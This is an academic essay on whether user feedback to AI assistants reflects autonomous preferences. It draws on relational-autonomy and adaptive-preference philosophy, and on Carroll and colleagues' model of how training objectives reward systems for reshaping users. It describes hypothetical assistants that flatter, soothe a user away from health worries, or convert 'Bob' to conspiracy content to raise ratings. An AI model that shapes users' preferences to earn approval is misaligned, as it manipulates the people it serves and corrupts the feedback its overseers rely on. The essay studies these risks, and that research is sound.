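Marina Oshana's theory centers on a person's situation: someone is autonomous if she has actual power and authority over matters of basic importance to her life. The deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison is still autonomous. He would lose his autonomy only once he was in a situation where someone else directed his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates Oshana from the strong substantive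 theorists, although *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh 2023) groups her with them. Stoljar later moved closer to Oshana's view, arguing that autonomous people must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss.

Similarly, we can ask whether the user can leave the assistant without serious loss. Ruth can't, because she would lose her bookings and accounts. The company holds the power over her, since it can raise its price knowing that she will pay.

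Oshana's theory concerns a person's life as a whole, whereas a developer needs to know about particular preferences. Ruth could lack control over her business and still have an autonomous preference for short answers over long ones, so her dependence does not by itself discredit her ratings. But a developer can't infer from her continued use that she approves of the product, because someone who depends on a product will keep using it whether or not she likes it.

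### How the verdicts differ

The soothed Alice, whose assistant changed the subject until she stopped worrying about her health, differs from Ruth. Nothing in Alice's story suggests that she lost confidence in herself, and she could delete the assistant at any time.

| Account | Question about the user | Ruth | The soothed Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman | Would she have resisted if she had watched the preference develop? | No, she watched and approved | Probably, in the third week |
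| Benson | Does she still trust her own judgement? | No | Yes |
| Westlund | Can she answer a critic herself? | No | Unclear, since she has stopped thinking about it |
| Stoljar | Could she recognise a false norm behind the preference? | Doubtful | Yes, if distraction was the only influence |
| Raz | Does she have real alternatives to the assistant? | Few | Yes, including her doctor |
| Oshana | Can she leave without serious loss? | No | Yes |

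A developer who checked only the procedural conditions would accept Ruth's feedback and question Alice's, while one who checked only self-trust, alternatives and exit would do the reverse.

Walsh argues that defenders of procedural accounts should examine a choice over time, and that deference can be autonomous if the person was competent and authorised it when she began to defer, or when she continued. Competence here means being able to notice options where they exist and connect them to one's own life, values or goals. Ruth could do this two years ago, but it is uncertain whether she still can, since someone who thinks she has no business deciding may stop noticing that she has a choice. On this version of the procedural account, her low opinion of herself matters because it affects how she chooses, so the account doesn't need a separate requirement of self-worth.

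Ruth may also have chosen autonomously to live less autonomously. Walsh quotes the philosopher Garnett, who thinks that deferential wives may have chosen their lives autonomously even though those lives are "not so much self-authored as ghost-written". This description fits Ruth well. Her rating is good evidence that she wants instructions, but poor evidence about which instruction suits her, because she no longer compares them using her own view.

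### Prunkl's two dimensions

Policy documents on AI often promise to protect human autonomy, but they mean different things by it. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) points out that a European Commission expert group understands it as freedom from unjustified coercion, deception or manipulation, while others want to protect people's power to make decisions. Prunkl explains the difference by dividing autonomy into two dimensions. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. *Agency* means that she can act on them and has meaningful options.

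AI systems can affect authenticity by exploiting weaknesses in people's decision-making, by spreading false beliefs, or by limiting what people see until they adapt their preferences to it. The risks to agency include surveillance, paternalism, biased systems that deny people opportunities, and a loss of competence when people routinely hand their decisions to AI. Prunkl tests for effects on authenticity by asking whether a system unwarrantedly distorts someone's beliefs, motives or decisions, and for effects on agency by asking whether it limits their basic liberties or opportunities or prevents them from carrying out important decisions.

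This division helps because the two kinds of harm need different remedies. Ending the distraction would help Alice but not Ruth, who needs her records in a form she can take elsewhere. For the first kind, Prunkl follows Christman and recommends asking users whether, on reflection, they endorse their decisions.

The two dimensions overlap. Prunkl lists loss of competence under agency, but a user who can no longer weigh a decision will also struggle to reflect on where her preferences came from. Ruth's belief that her opinion is worthless does not fit neatly under either dimension. It belongs to a third that Catriona Mackenzie calls self-authorisation, which means regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's own life. Benson's and Westlund's conditions also belong there.

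### Khader's objection

Serene Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that feminists should reject the most demanding of these theories, which make decent social conditions part of autonomy itself. Khader argues that such theories have perverse results when people apply them to an unjust world. This criticism covers Oshana's and Mackenzie's theories and Stoljar's later view, but not Westlund's.

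Part of the argument concerns autonomy as an ideal to live up to. Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and suppresses her irritation, because colleagues will otherwise think her unprofessional or aggressive. Complying helps her career but reinforces the expectation. If autonomy means having the opportunities that count as success where she lives, she has to comply to live up to it. But if it means living as an equal, she has to act as though the penalties did not exist, and she will suffer them. Ruth would be in a similar position if someone advised her to start running the guest house by herself tomorrow.

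The other part concerns paternalism, or interfering with someone for her own good. The usual argument against it is that it violates her autonomy. If oppressed people are by definition less autonomous, that argument protects them less than it protects everyone else, although others already tend to dismiss their judgement. Outsiders who discount what oppressed people say also make mistakes. In an essay for The Philosopher, Khader gives the example of girls who leave school early. Campaigners who don't listen to them may miss that the girls are escaping violence at school, or that marriage offers more security than staying on. Some programmes have made things worse by denying girls who leave school access to small loans.

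Defenders have several replies. Oshana answers that social conditions take away people's autonomy, and that a theory only describes the loss. Stoljar argues that her account supports giving women the freedom to do otherwise, not forcing them to use it. Mackenzie says that a person is entitled to freedom from coercion because she is rational, not because she is autonomous. A related charge is that demanding theories are insulting, which Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, describes as common in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments by Daventry and Stoljar that merely judging someone non-autonomous does not imply disrespect. More recently, Humphries (2025) defends accounts like Oshana's in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

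Khader finds the replies from Oshana, Stoljar and Mackenzie ad hoc or beside the point. Khader argues that people can choose which concept of autonomy to use, and should consider what others will do with it. Providing an opportunity sometimes requires coercion, such as compulsory vaccination to give people the opportunity not to catch rubella. Khader also asks what anyone gains by calling options "autonomy" rather than "opportunity" if something other than deprivation of options determines when interference is wrong.

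The defenders are right that "her preference is not autonomous" does not entail "we may override it" without a further premise. Khader's stronger point is that officials and experts assume that premise so readily that theorists can't ignore it. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

### How far it carries over to AI users

The objection is weaker here because using an assistant does not make someone a member of an oppressed group, and leaving her ratings out of a training set does not coerce her. But it does deprive her of influence over how the next model behaves, and some of the substantive conditions would do this to particular kinds of people. Imagine two patients who give an assistant's medical answers the same ratings for the same reasons, but one lives near three clinics and the other has no doctor within reach.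 A developer who kept only the ratings of users with real alternatives would keep the first patient's and discard the second's, though the second needed the assistant more. Khader warns about this kind of unequal treatment, and it would fall on people who are poor, isolated or disabled.

A company that had made Ruth dependent would also have a conflict of interest, because it could cite her dependence as a reason to ignore her complaints about the product. This leaves open whether a developer may ever override what users say they want, but a theory that made it easier to ignore the most dependent users would be a poor basis for answering that question.

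The objection is weaker when the same conditions are used to judge the product. The wife in Oshana's example lives among institutions that neither she nor her husband could change alone, whereas the company that holds Ruth's accounts could let her export them. If she can't leave without serious loss, the company has a reason to make leaving easier and to stop counting her continued use as approval. Neither step requires treating her as incompetent, and she can keep rating the answers in the meantime.

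## Can feedback given without coercion still fail to be autonomous?

Nobody threatened Alice or Ruth to get their ratings. A developer might think that this settles the matter, since people who rate a product freely seem to be speaking for themselves. The case against that inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Coercion changes what a person chooses by threatening her with worse consequences, and leaves what she wants as it was.
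2. Autonomy can also fail earlier, when a person forms the preferences that she later chooses by.
3. Feedback that expresses a preference is autonomous only if the preference is.
4. So feedback can be free of coercion and still not be autonomous.

A developer can't conclude that feedback is autonomous just because no one was threatened, but how much uncoerced feedback lacks autonomy is a separate question.

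### Does coercion leave preferences alone?

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives the example of a man who hands his wallet to a robber under threat. Handing it over does not make the robber its owner. The man's preferences have not changed. He would still like to keep both his wallet and his life, but the robber has taken that option away. An app that locked people out for giving low ratings would get high ratings in the same way. The company could get honest ratings again by dropping the threat.

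Prolonged coercion can change preferences too. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats less than she needs so that her husband and children can eat more than they need. Her society heavily penalizes women who refuse, and that pressure has led her to value the sacrifice. Premise 1 is therefore false if it is meant to cover everything coercion does, but the argument needs only the claim that some influences change preferences without coercion. Cases like hers also make the developer's position worse, because someone may rate an answer freely today based on a preference that threats produced years ago.

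Establishing that nobody coerced a user is also harder than it looks. Enoch doubts that anyone can define coercion without using moral terms. Suppose the company that runs Ruth's bookings says it will delete her accounts unless she moves to a more expensive plan. This is a threat if she is entitled to her accounts, but it may only be a hard bargain if she isn't.

Premise 3 should cover only feedback about what people want, not corrections of fact. If a user marks an answer as wrong because it gave the wrong departure time for a train, it doesn't matter how she came to prefer trains. A rating can still be a person's own decision, in the sense that she has the last word on it, even when the preference behind it is not her own.

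Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Procedural and substantive theories both allow that autonomy can fail as preferences form, but disagree about when it does. The most useful precedent is the debate over adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people have adjusted to fit the options they have.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" with an old fable, which Colburn (2011) retells in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. A fox sees some grapes on a vine but can't reach them. He says they are sour anyway and stops wanting them. Nobody has threatened the fox, and he has learned nothing new about the grapes.

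On Enoch's narrower account, a fox who walks away from grapes has adapted his preference only if he would now turn the grapes down even if he could have them. His preference has not adapted if he still thinks that the grapes are sweet but out of reach, or if he decides that the climb would be too tiring. Enoch also imagines a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. If she always ranked philosophy above law, that ranking has not adapted. Her preferences have adapted if she comes to rank philosophy above composing *because* she can't compose.

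Suppose a bank replaces its human advisers with an AI assistant and asks customers to pick the better of two answers. One customer would still rather talk to a person, but he picks the clearer answer. That choice is just as much his own, even though he didn't much want either option. Another customer has convinced himself that he wouldn't want a human adviser even if the bank still had one, so his preference has adapted to what is available. Both customers pick the same answer, and developers can't tell them apart from the data because a human adviser was never one of the options.

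Elster thought that adaptation undermines autonomy, and contrasted it with character planning, in which a person knowingly trains herself to want what she can have. Colburn argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to separate the two. The fact that adaptation is unconscious isn't enough to show that it undermines autonomy, since people don't consciously cultivate a desire for food or sleep either. Elster also treated autonomy as what remains after removing the desires that come from faulty mechanisms, so it would be circular to call a mechanism faulty because it undermines autonomy.

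Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to pick out the ones that aren't. Enoch agrees that adapting can be wise, but thinks it often involves reasons of the wrong kind. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teenager would be happier if she stopped wanting to compose, but that doesn't make composing any less worthwhile. Enoch does not think this sort of irrationality makes a preference less a person's own, so if some adaptive preferences lack autonomy, there must be another explanation.

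### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn explains this by covert influence. On this account, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person has not decided for herself if the explanation for her preference is *necessarily* hidden from her, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she knew it. The fox, for example, could not go on rejecting the grapes as sour if he realised that he called them sour only because they were out of reach.

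Colburn borrows a second example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience want ice cream in the interval and think this is because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the adverts, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may disown the craving. Either way, the adverts alone no longer explain a sincere preference. Colburn does not object to influences that people merely fail to notice. Those would include most of what has formed anyone's tastes.

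Flattery from an assistant often works like the adverts. A user who rates praise of her writing highly usually thinks the praise is perceptive. If she learned that the assistant praises every draft in the same terms, she would either stop being impressed or admit that she just likes compliments. By contrast, a user may like bullet points only because her assistant has always used them. She can know this and go on liking them, so on Colburn's account the influence is not covert.

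The soothed Alice is closer to the cinema audience. The assistant probably could not have eased her worries if it had announced each time that it was changing the subject because calm users give better ratings. Ruth's daughter showed her the whole pattern and Ruth approved of it, so her preference doesn't have a covert explanation, whatever else is wrong with it. A note in Colburn's published article covers the version of Alice who asks the assistant to steer her away from brooding. According to the note, someone who has failed to change her own character might ask an expert in covert persuasion to change it, and the crucial decision would still have been an open one.

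In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Some such preferences do look harmless. A man might go into medicine to impress his father, and the motive might work only because he doesn't recognise it. Thirty years later, few people would deny that his commitment to medicine is his own. Colburn could answer that the man has since found other reasons to be a doctor, so the old motive no longer explains his commitment. That seems right, but then the test should apply to what sustains a preference now as well as to what started it.

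Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If so, when an assistant covertly gives its users a taste for flattery, flattering them does not make their lives go better.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

A preference can be faulty even if nothing is wrong with what the person wants. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that altruistic preferences can be deeply admirable if people form them in another way. The fault must then lie in how the preference was formed, although outside influence alone isn't enough to make it faulty.

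Enoch answers that some of these histories involve injustice. The woman who starves herself may endorse her preference without any inner conflict, which Enoch thinks may show how deep the oppression goes. Another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that doesn't expect it of her, and her preference could be entirely her own. Enoch therefore proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice helped to shape it, meaning a violation of the person's own rights or entitlements. By this standard, the fox's preference can still be autonomous. But if Aesop had taken away grapes that belonged to the fox, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, the new preference would not be autonomous.

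An injustice undermines a preference's autonomy only if it shapes the preference "in the appropriate way". If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and she comes to love playing it, the kidnapping is part of the cause. But Enoch thinks her love of the piano can be fully autonomous, because the injustice is incidental to it. He has no exact rule for such cases. Autonomy also comes in degrees, which depend on how serious the injustice is and how large a part it played. A person can make a preference shaped by injustice her own by endorsing it later, perhaps once she understands what was wrong with its origin.

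Pettigrew offers two counterexamples. In one, a self-reliant gay man in a homophobic society can't fight the attacks and police intimidation alone. He grudgingly joins a group of activists and comes to prefer working with others, even to succeeding by himself. Oppression directly produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous. In the other, a society corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel but doesn't criticize boys, because it thinks boys are naturally wise. Because of this injustice, the women end up with better values than the men. Enoch could say that the activist has made his preference his own because he knows what he is fighting. That answer is less convincing for the women, who may never have thought about their upbringing.

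Pettigrew's other criticism is that Enoch's account may be circular. Whether a system is unjust seems to depend partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, excluding those they adapted in a bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether they adapted a preference in a bad way depends partly on whether the system is unjust. If a system creates exactly the preferences that it then satisfies, there may be no fact about whether it is unjust.

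Pettigrew has whole societies in mind, but an assistant trained on satisfaction could become a system of this kind. Alice ended up satisfied because her assistant had changed what would satisfy her. To decide whether it treated her unjustly, we need a wrong we can identify without relying on her later satisfaction.

The company may have committed an injustice by not honoring Alice's original request. If it promised that the assistant would follow such requests, she was entitled to have the assistant refuse her, even if her feelings later changed. Lying to her about her health would also wrong her, as would using her medical details without her agreement to work out when she was easiest to distract. Enoch does not limit injustice to politics, so a single company could commit one, and he allows an earlier violation of autonomy to count. He rules out only the circular claim that the company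 wronged Alice simply by making this very preference non-autonomous.

Many cases will involve no such injustice. An assistant might be honest and follow every instruction, but have a warm manner that its users gradually come to prefer. Enoch's condition doesn't count against that preference, but the preference could still be non-autonomous, because he presents injustice as one of several sources of non-autonomy.

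Dale Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, this cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, responds with an account of what makes adaptive preferences irrational. If Dorsey is right, a developer should not discount someone's ratings merely because she has adapted to a product. This is compatible with premise 2, since Colburn attributes the problem to concealment and Enoch attributes it to injustice, and either can occur without adaptation.

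A sceptic could take Dorsey's idea further and say that the starving woman's case troubles us because she is starving, not because of any lack of autonomy. The cinema audience is better evidence for premise 2, because a tub of ice cream does them little harm and we still hesitate to call the craving their own.

### Three ways to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who has written a series of essays on AI and value change, also uses a harmless preference as her example, describing three people who come to love jazz by different routes.

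Daniel's friend takes him to a jazz concert, where he falls asleep. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first, but eventually loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz until a video recommender system starts showing them a lot of videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, and are going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

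In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann judges a value change by how far the person directs it and can correct its course, for instance by slowing or stopping it. Ammann calls the change illegitimate if the person lacks this ability or something significantly impedes it. Daniel chose to start and could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology so that she could no longer direct what was happening to her.

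Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to reflect and stop. But Finley faced far less pressure than the cult put on Elsa.

Finley's case is the most relevant of the three here, because Elsa's cult used what Ammann calls coercive persuasion, so her case has little bearing on uncoerced feedback. Finley clearly didn't choose the direction of the change. But that can't settle whether their feedback is autonomous, because people often come to love things they found by chance, such as a song on the radio. Whether Finley could have changed course seems more important, and to do that they would have needed some idea of what was happening. The soothed Alice could have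 closed the app on any evening, but she didn't know there was anything to stop. Ruth knew, and asked for more, but she would now find it hard to change her mind.

The test has a drawback, which Ammann accepts. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful. Under the test, pressing it would be wrong unless people could back out, even if they would all be glad of the result. Ammann presents the test as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education, where children have rather little control over what changes them.

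### Manipulation, or someone else's reasons?

What went wrong with the soothed Alice would usually be called manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted in Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They require the influence to be hidden intentionally. Colburn's notion of covert influence doesn't require intention, only an explanation that could no longer hold if the person knew it.

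Graff can see why one would think manipulation requires an intention. He imagines a woman who has been looking at photographs of her friends' parties and feels dissatisfied with her own life. A friend who knows nothing of this asks her to a concert, and she agrees because of her mood. The friend hasn't manipulated her. But suppose a social media platform shows her the photographs and then an advert for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that this order produces clicks. If manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear whose intention that would be here. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and attributing them to algorithms is even more controversial. It may also be true that none of the employees intended or foresaw the effect.

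Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff also discusses, do not require intention. They hold that a behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the influence in question. The friend's invitation does not meet this condition, since the friend would have sent it whatever mood the woman was in. But the platform showed her the advert at that moment because people in her mood click on it, which does meet the condition. So does the behaviour of Alice's assistant, which soothed her because soothing raised her satisfaction. Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This makes manipulation hard to prove in individual cases, but a developer who knows what the training rewarded has at least some idea of what the system learned to bring about.

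*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) analyses manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In Alice's case, there was an incentive, because the training rewarded her satisfaction, and there was covertness, because she did not notice the pattern. It is disputable whether the assistant intended anything and whether she is worse off. Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires all four would have to settle both disputes before calling her case manipulation.

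Graff proposes that influence can be wrong even without a manipulator. Other things being equal, it is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. A housing company is to blame when its neglected building collapses on the tenants, whatever the company intended. He holds that an autonomous person must be able to act on considerations that actually count in favour of what she does, and that her reasons must fit her wider commitments and plans.

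The persuaded Alice meets both conditions. The facts about her illness were relevant to what she should eat, and she gave up her plan knowingly. Graff allows for this, since he holds that someone who has made a decision should either carry it out or knowingly revoke it. The soothed Alice did neither, because her plan lapsed.

Influencing someone with good reasons can still fail the condition about commitments. Graff imagines a man who has decided, after long thought, to give his limited charity money to wildlife conservation. An acquaintance who knows this describes the suffering of starving children so vividly that he is likely to give it to famine relief instead. The children's suffering is a good reason to donate, but the acquaintance has made it harder for the man to act on his decision about what matters most to him. An assistant could do the same to Alice by truthfully mentioning the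 pleasures of fast food whenever she sounded tired.

Graff's approach is more practical for judging feedback than a theory of manipulation, because a developer can use it without identifying a manipulator. However, the developer needs some record of the user's earlier commitments. The approach also doesn't settle what makes a reason good, so it won't resolve disagreements about Ruth's reasons.

### Parents, teachers and friends

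The strongest objection is that other people shape everyone's preferences. A mother who praises her daughter for reading may give her a lifelong love of books, and nobody thinks this makes the love any less the daughter's own. It seems arbitrary to object only when the praise comes from an AI assistant.

Like Christman, Enoch and Colburn don't require people to create their own preferences from nothing. But that doesn't answer the objection, because parents and friends also use the methods that supposedly undermine autonomy. A father hides vegetables in the pasta sauce until his son likes them. A friend changes the subject whenever you mention your former husband, until you think about him less. If hidden influence undermines autonomy, it should do so in these cases too.

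Feedback given without coercion probably does fail to be fully autonomous to some extent. Enoch accepts that many of our preferences may be less than fully autonomous, but thinks this is a worry about politics, or perhaps the human condition, and not about the theory. Because autonomy comes in degrees, this doesn't put everyone in the soothed Alice's position. Graff gives a similar reply to Nys and Engelen, who point out that accidents of our surroundings often lead us away from rational standards anyway. Graff thinks the test is whether an influence is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

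The methods also mean different things in different relationships. Good parents explain more and hide less as a child grows up, and they expect her to disagree with them eventually. The friend who changes the subject would stop if you said you needed to talk. An assistant could behave this way too, so the objection does show that an influence is not wrong merely because it comes from a machine. Any relevant difference must lie in how the assistant influences people and what its developer does with the result.

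One possible difference between an assistant and a friend is that training can optimise the assistant for approval. People want approval too, but a good friend will risk losing yours to tell you something important. Graff notes that a decent persuader plays on someone's feelings only for the sake of reasons he thinks are particularly important, whereas a curation algorithm exploits any mood that improves its score. This difference is real but depends on the developer, who can also train an assistant on signals that limit flattery.

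Personalisation is less clearly a difference, since a good teacher adapts to each pupil. It becomes a problem when a system uses what it knows to find someone's weak moments. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, saying that the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure". Facebook denied that it had used this to target adverts. An assistant may not need to infer these feelings, because its users tell it about them. Friends usually know each other's weaknesses, but a user has no comparable knowledge of an assistant.

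An influence that reaches many people doesn't make any one person's preference less her own. A woman who loves Mozart because of a broadcast has the same claim to her taste whether ten people were listening or ten million. But the reach of an influence does affect what a developer can learn from feedback. If a thousand people with different upbringings all prefer warm answers, their agreement is some evidence that warm answers are good. If they have all been using the same assistant, their agreement may only reflect its influence. Ammann suggests that an assistant could improve its measured performance by narrowing a person's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. A commenter on Ammann's essay objects that systems need not make people more predictable, and that today's recommenders may make tastes more uniform by accident. Even accidental uniformity would make the thousand ratings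 less independent.

The most important difference is that the developer has a stake in the feedback. It treats ratings as evidence that its product is good, and may train the next model on them. Few parents or teachers are in that position, but a father would be if he brought up his son never to contradict him and then cited the son's lack of complaints as proof that he was a good father. At forty, the son's respect for his father may well be his own, but we wouldn't accept his silence as evidence about how his father treated him.

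## Do training objectives reward a system for shaping preferences, and can they be changed?

A developer's stake in its users' ratings affects its system's behavior through the training objective, the quantity the system is trained to maximize. If a system can score higher by changing what people want, training will tend to make it do so. Whether it can depends on which of a person's evaluations the objective counts when those evaluations change, a choice developers seldom spell out.

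Carroll and colleagues, who told the story of Alice, built a mathematical model to make this choice explicit.

### A decision problem in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A fixed reward function scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. The number of steps in that total is the *horizon*, written H.

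In a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the scoring can change too. It has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ after action a. Because θ′ can depend on a, the system can change the person as well as the world.

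Because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as wants, a change in it is not always preference shaping in the strict sense.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he stays in his original state or returns to it. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

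| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to be shown the content even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants to see it even if he stops believing. So the best policy by original Bob's scores never shows him the content, and the best policy by converted Bob's scores always does. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the scores of every version of the person.

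A developer resolves the ambiguity, knowingly or not, by choosing an objective U(ξ), which assigns a number to each trajectory ξ, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. The developer still has to choose even if Bob's mind is treated as part of the state of the world and a single reward function depends on it, because the score for each step must use some version of Bob's evaluation. The most natural reading uses Bob as he is at that step, which is one of the riskier choices.

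### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system influenced Bob, we have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Let ξ^θ stand for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The inaction baseline is the probability distribution over such sequences under π_noop. A policy π influences the person if

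$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it. The baseline is how Bob's preferences would have developed without the system. He might have changed his mind about many things anyway, and only departures from that course count as influence.

A training objective can create an incentive to shape preferences even if the system has no plan or intention to do so. Some earlier definitions, based on causal diagrams, count an incentive only where controlling something would improve the system's score. Carroll and colleagues want to include side effects, and give the example of an objective that rewards a system for acting as randomly as possible. The score doesn't depend on people, but if random behaviour happens to change them, every optimal policy will influence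 them. Although "incentive" is a slightly odd word for this, the broad definition is more useful for judging feedback, because an accidental shift in preferences alters later ratings as much as a deliberate one.

Doing nothing is often hard to define. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something, in some order. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in an example about clickbait, because a site that ranked posts by upvotes would probably serve it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For someone who has used an assistant daily for ten years, the baseline is how their life would have gone without it, which nobody has observed. The baseline may also include manipulation, since Bob might have found the same conspiracies through a friend.

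### Converting Bob in three steps

Suppose the system interacts with Bob three times, starting from his original state. A real-time objective scores each step by how Bob evaluates it at that step. A final-reward objective scores all three steps by how he would evaluate them at the end, while an initial-reward objective scores them by how he would have evaluated them at the start.

| Objective | Show the content every time | Do nothing every time | Better policy |
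|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Convert him |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Convert him |
| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Leave him alone |

Under real-time reward, original Bob judges the first exposure and hates it, but converted Bob judges the next two. None of the six sequences that mix exposure with inaction scores above 10. With only two steps, conversion would score 0 and inaction 20, so converting him is worthwhile only because there is a third step. Under final reward, converted Bob also judges the first exposure, and his approval replaces the objection he had at the time. Conversion therefore scores higher than inaction even with a single step, 100 to 10.

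The argument for accepting the real-time verdict and converting Bob is that, if the numbers are right, converted Bob gains more than original Bob loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this comparison requires adding up a person's welfare over time and measuring both Bobs on a common scale, and that scholars dispute both steps. Original Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly when the horizon is longer, because converted Bob could respond by scoring the content higher, and each could keep answering the other with a more extreme score indefinitely.

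Another of their examples is a stronger case against real-time reward, because both versions of the person would rather the system did nothing. Before the change, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. But over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the change makes her score both options higher. A company tracking its average rating would see it rise while the system did what neither version of her wanted.

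### Which objectives do developers already use?

Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods to these objectives. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually treat clicks and other engagement as the reward. Each click comes from the user as she is at the time, so the objective resembles real-time reward. Training an assistant on thumbs-up clicks after every turn of a conversation would be similar. If users instead rated the whole conversation at the end, the objective would resemble final reward.

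The usual form of RLHF is harder to classify, because the classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, an annotator's judgement resembles final reward, since she reads the whole answer before scoring it and the earlier sentences may affect her view of the later ones. If each answer is a step, training maximises only the score of the next answer, which makes the objective *myopic*.

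Initial reward is the objective when a developer learns someone's preferences first and then trains a system to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user called Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer records his preferences, the chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

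These matches are approximate. They assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from the interaction, that different people change in similar ways, and that training covers enough cases. When those assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgements of different people at different times, and the system optimises an evaluation that perhaps nobody ever held. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to also create incentives for the system to influence people.

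The model describes what a perfect optimiser would do if it knew how people change. Real training falls well short of that, so an influence incentive is a reason to check a deployed system for influence but does not prove there is any.

### Eight objectives and what they recommend

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R_θ(t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and training maximises the expected value of each formula. The verdicts are for Bob in his original state.

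| Objective | What training looks for | Verdict on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Convert him if there are three or more steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Convert him at any horizon | Ignores everything he thought earlier |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leave him alone | Can lock in his starting preferences, or change him anyway |
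| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | Leave him alone | Gives no credit for improving on the baseline, and can still change him |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, only for policies with $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Leave him alone | Takes no account of later harm, and limits what the system can do |
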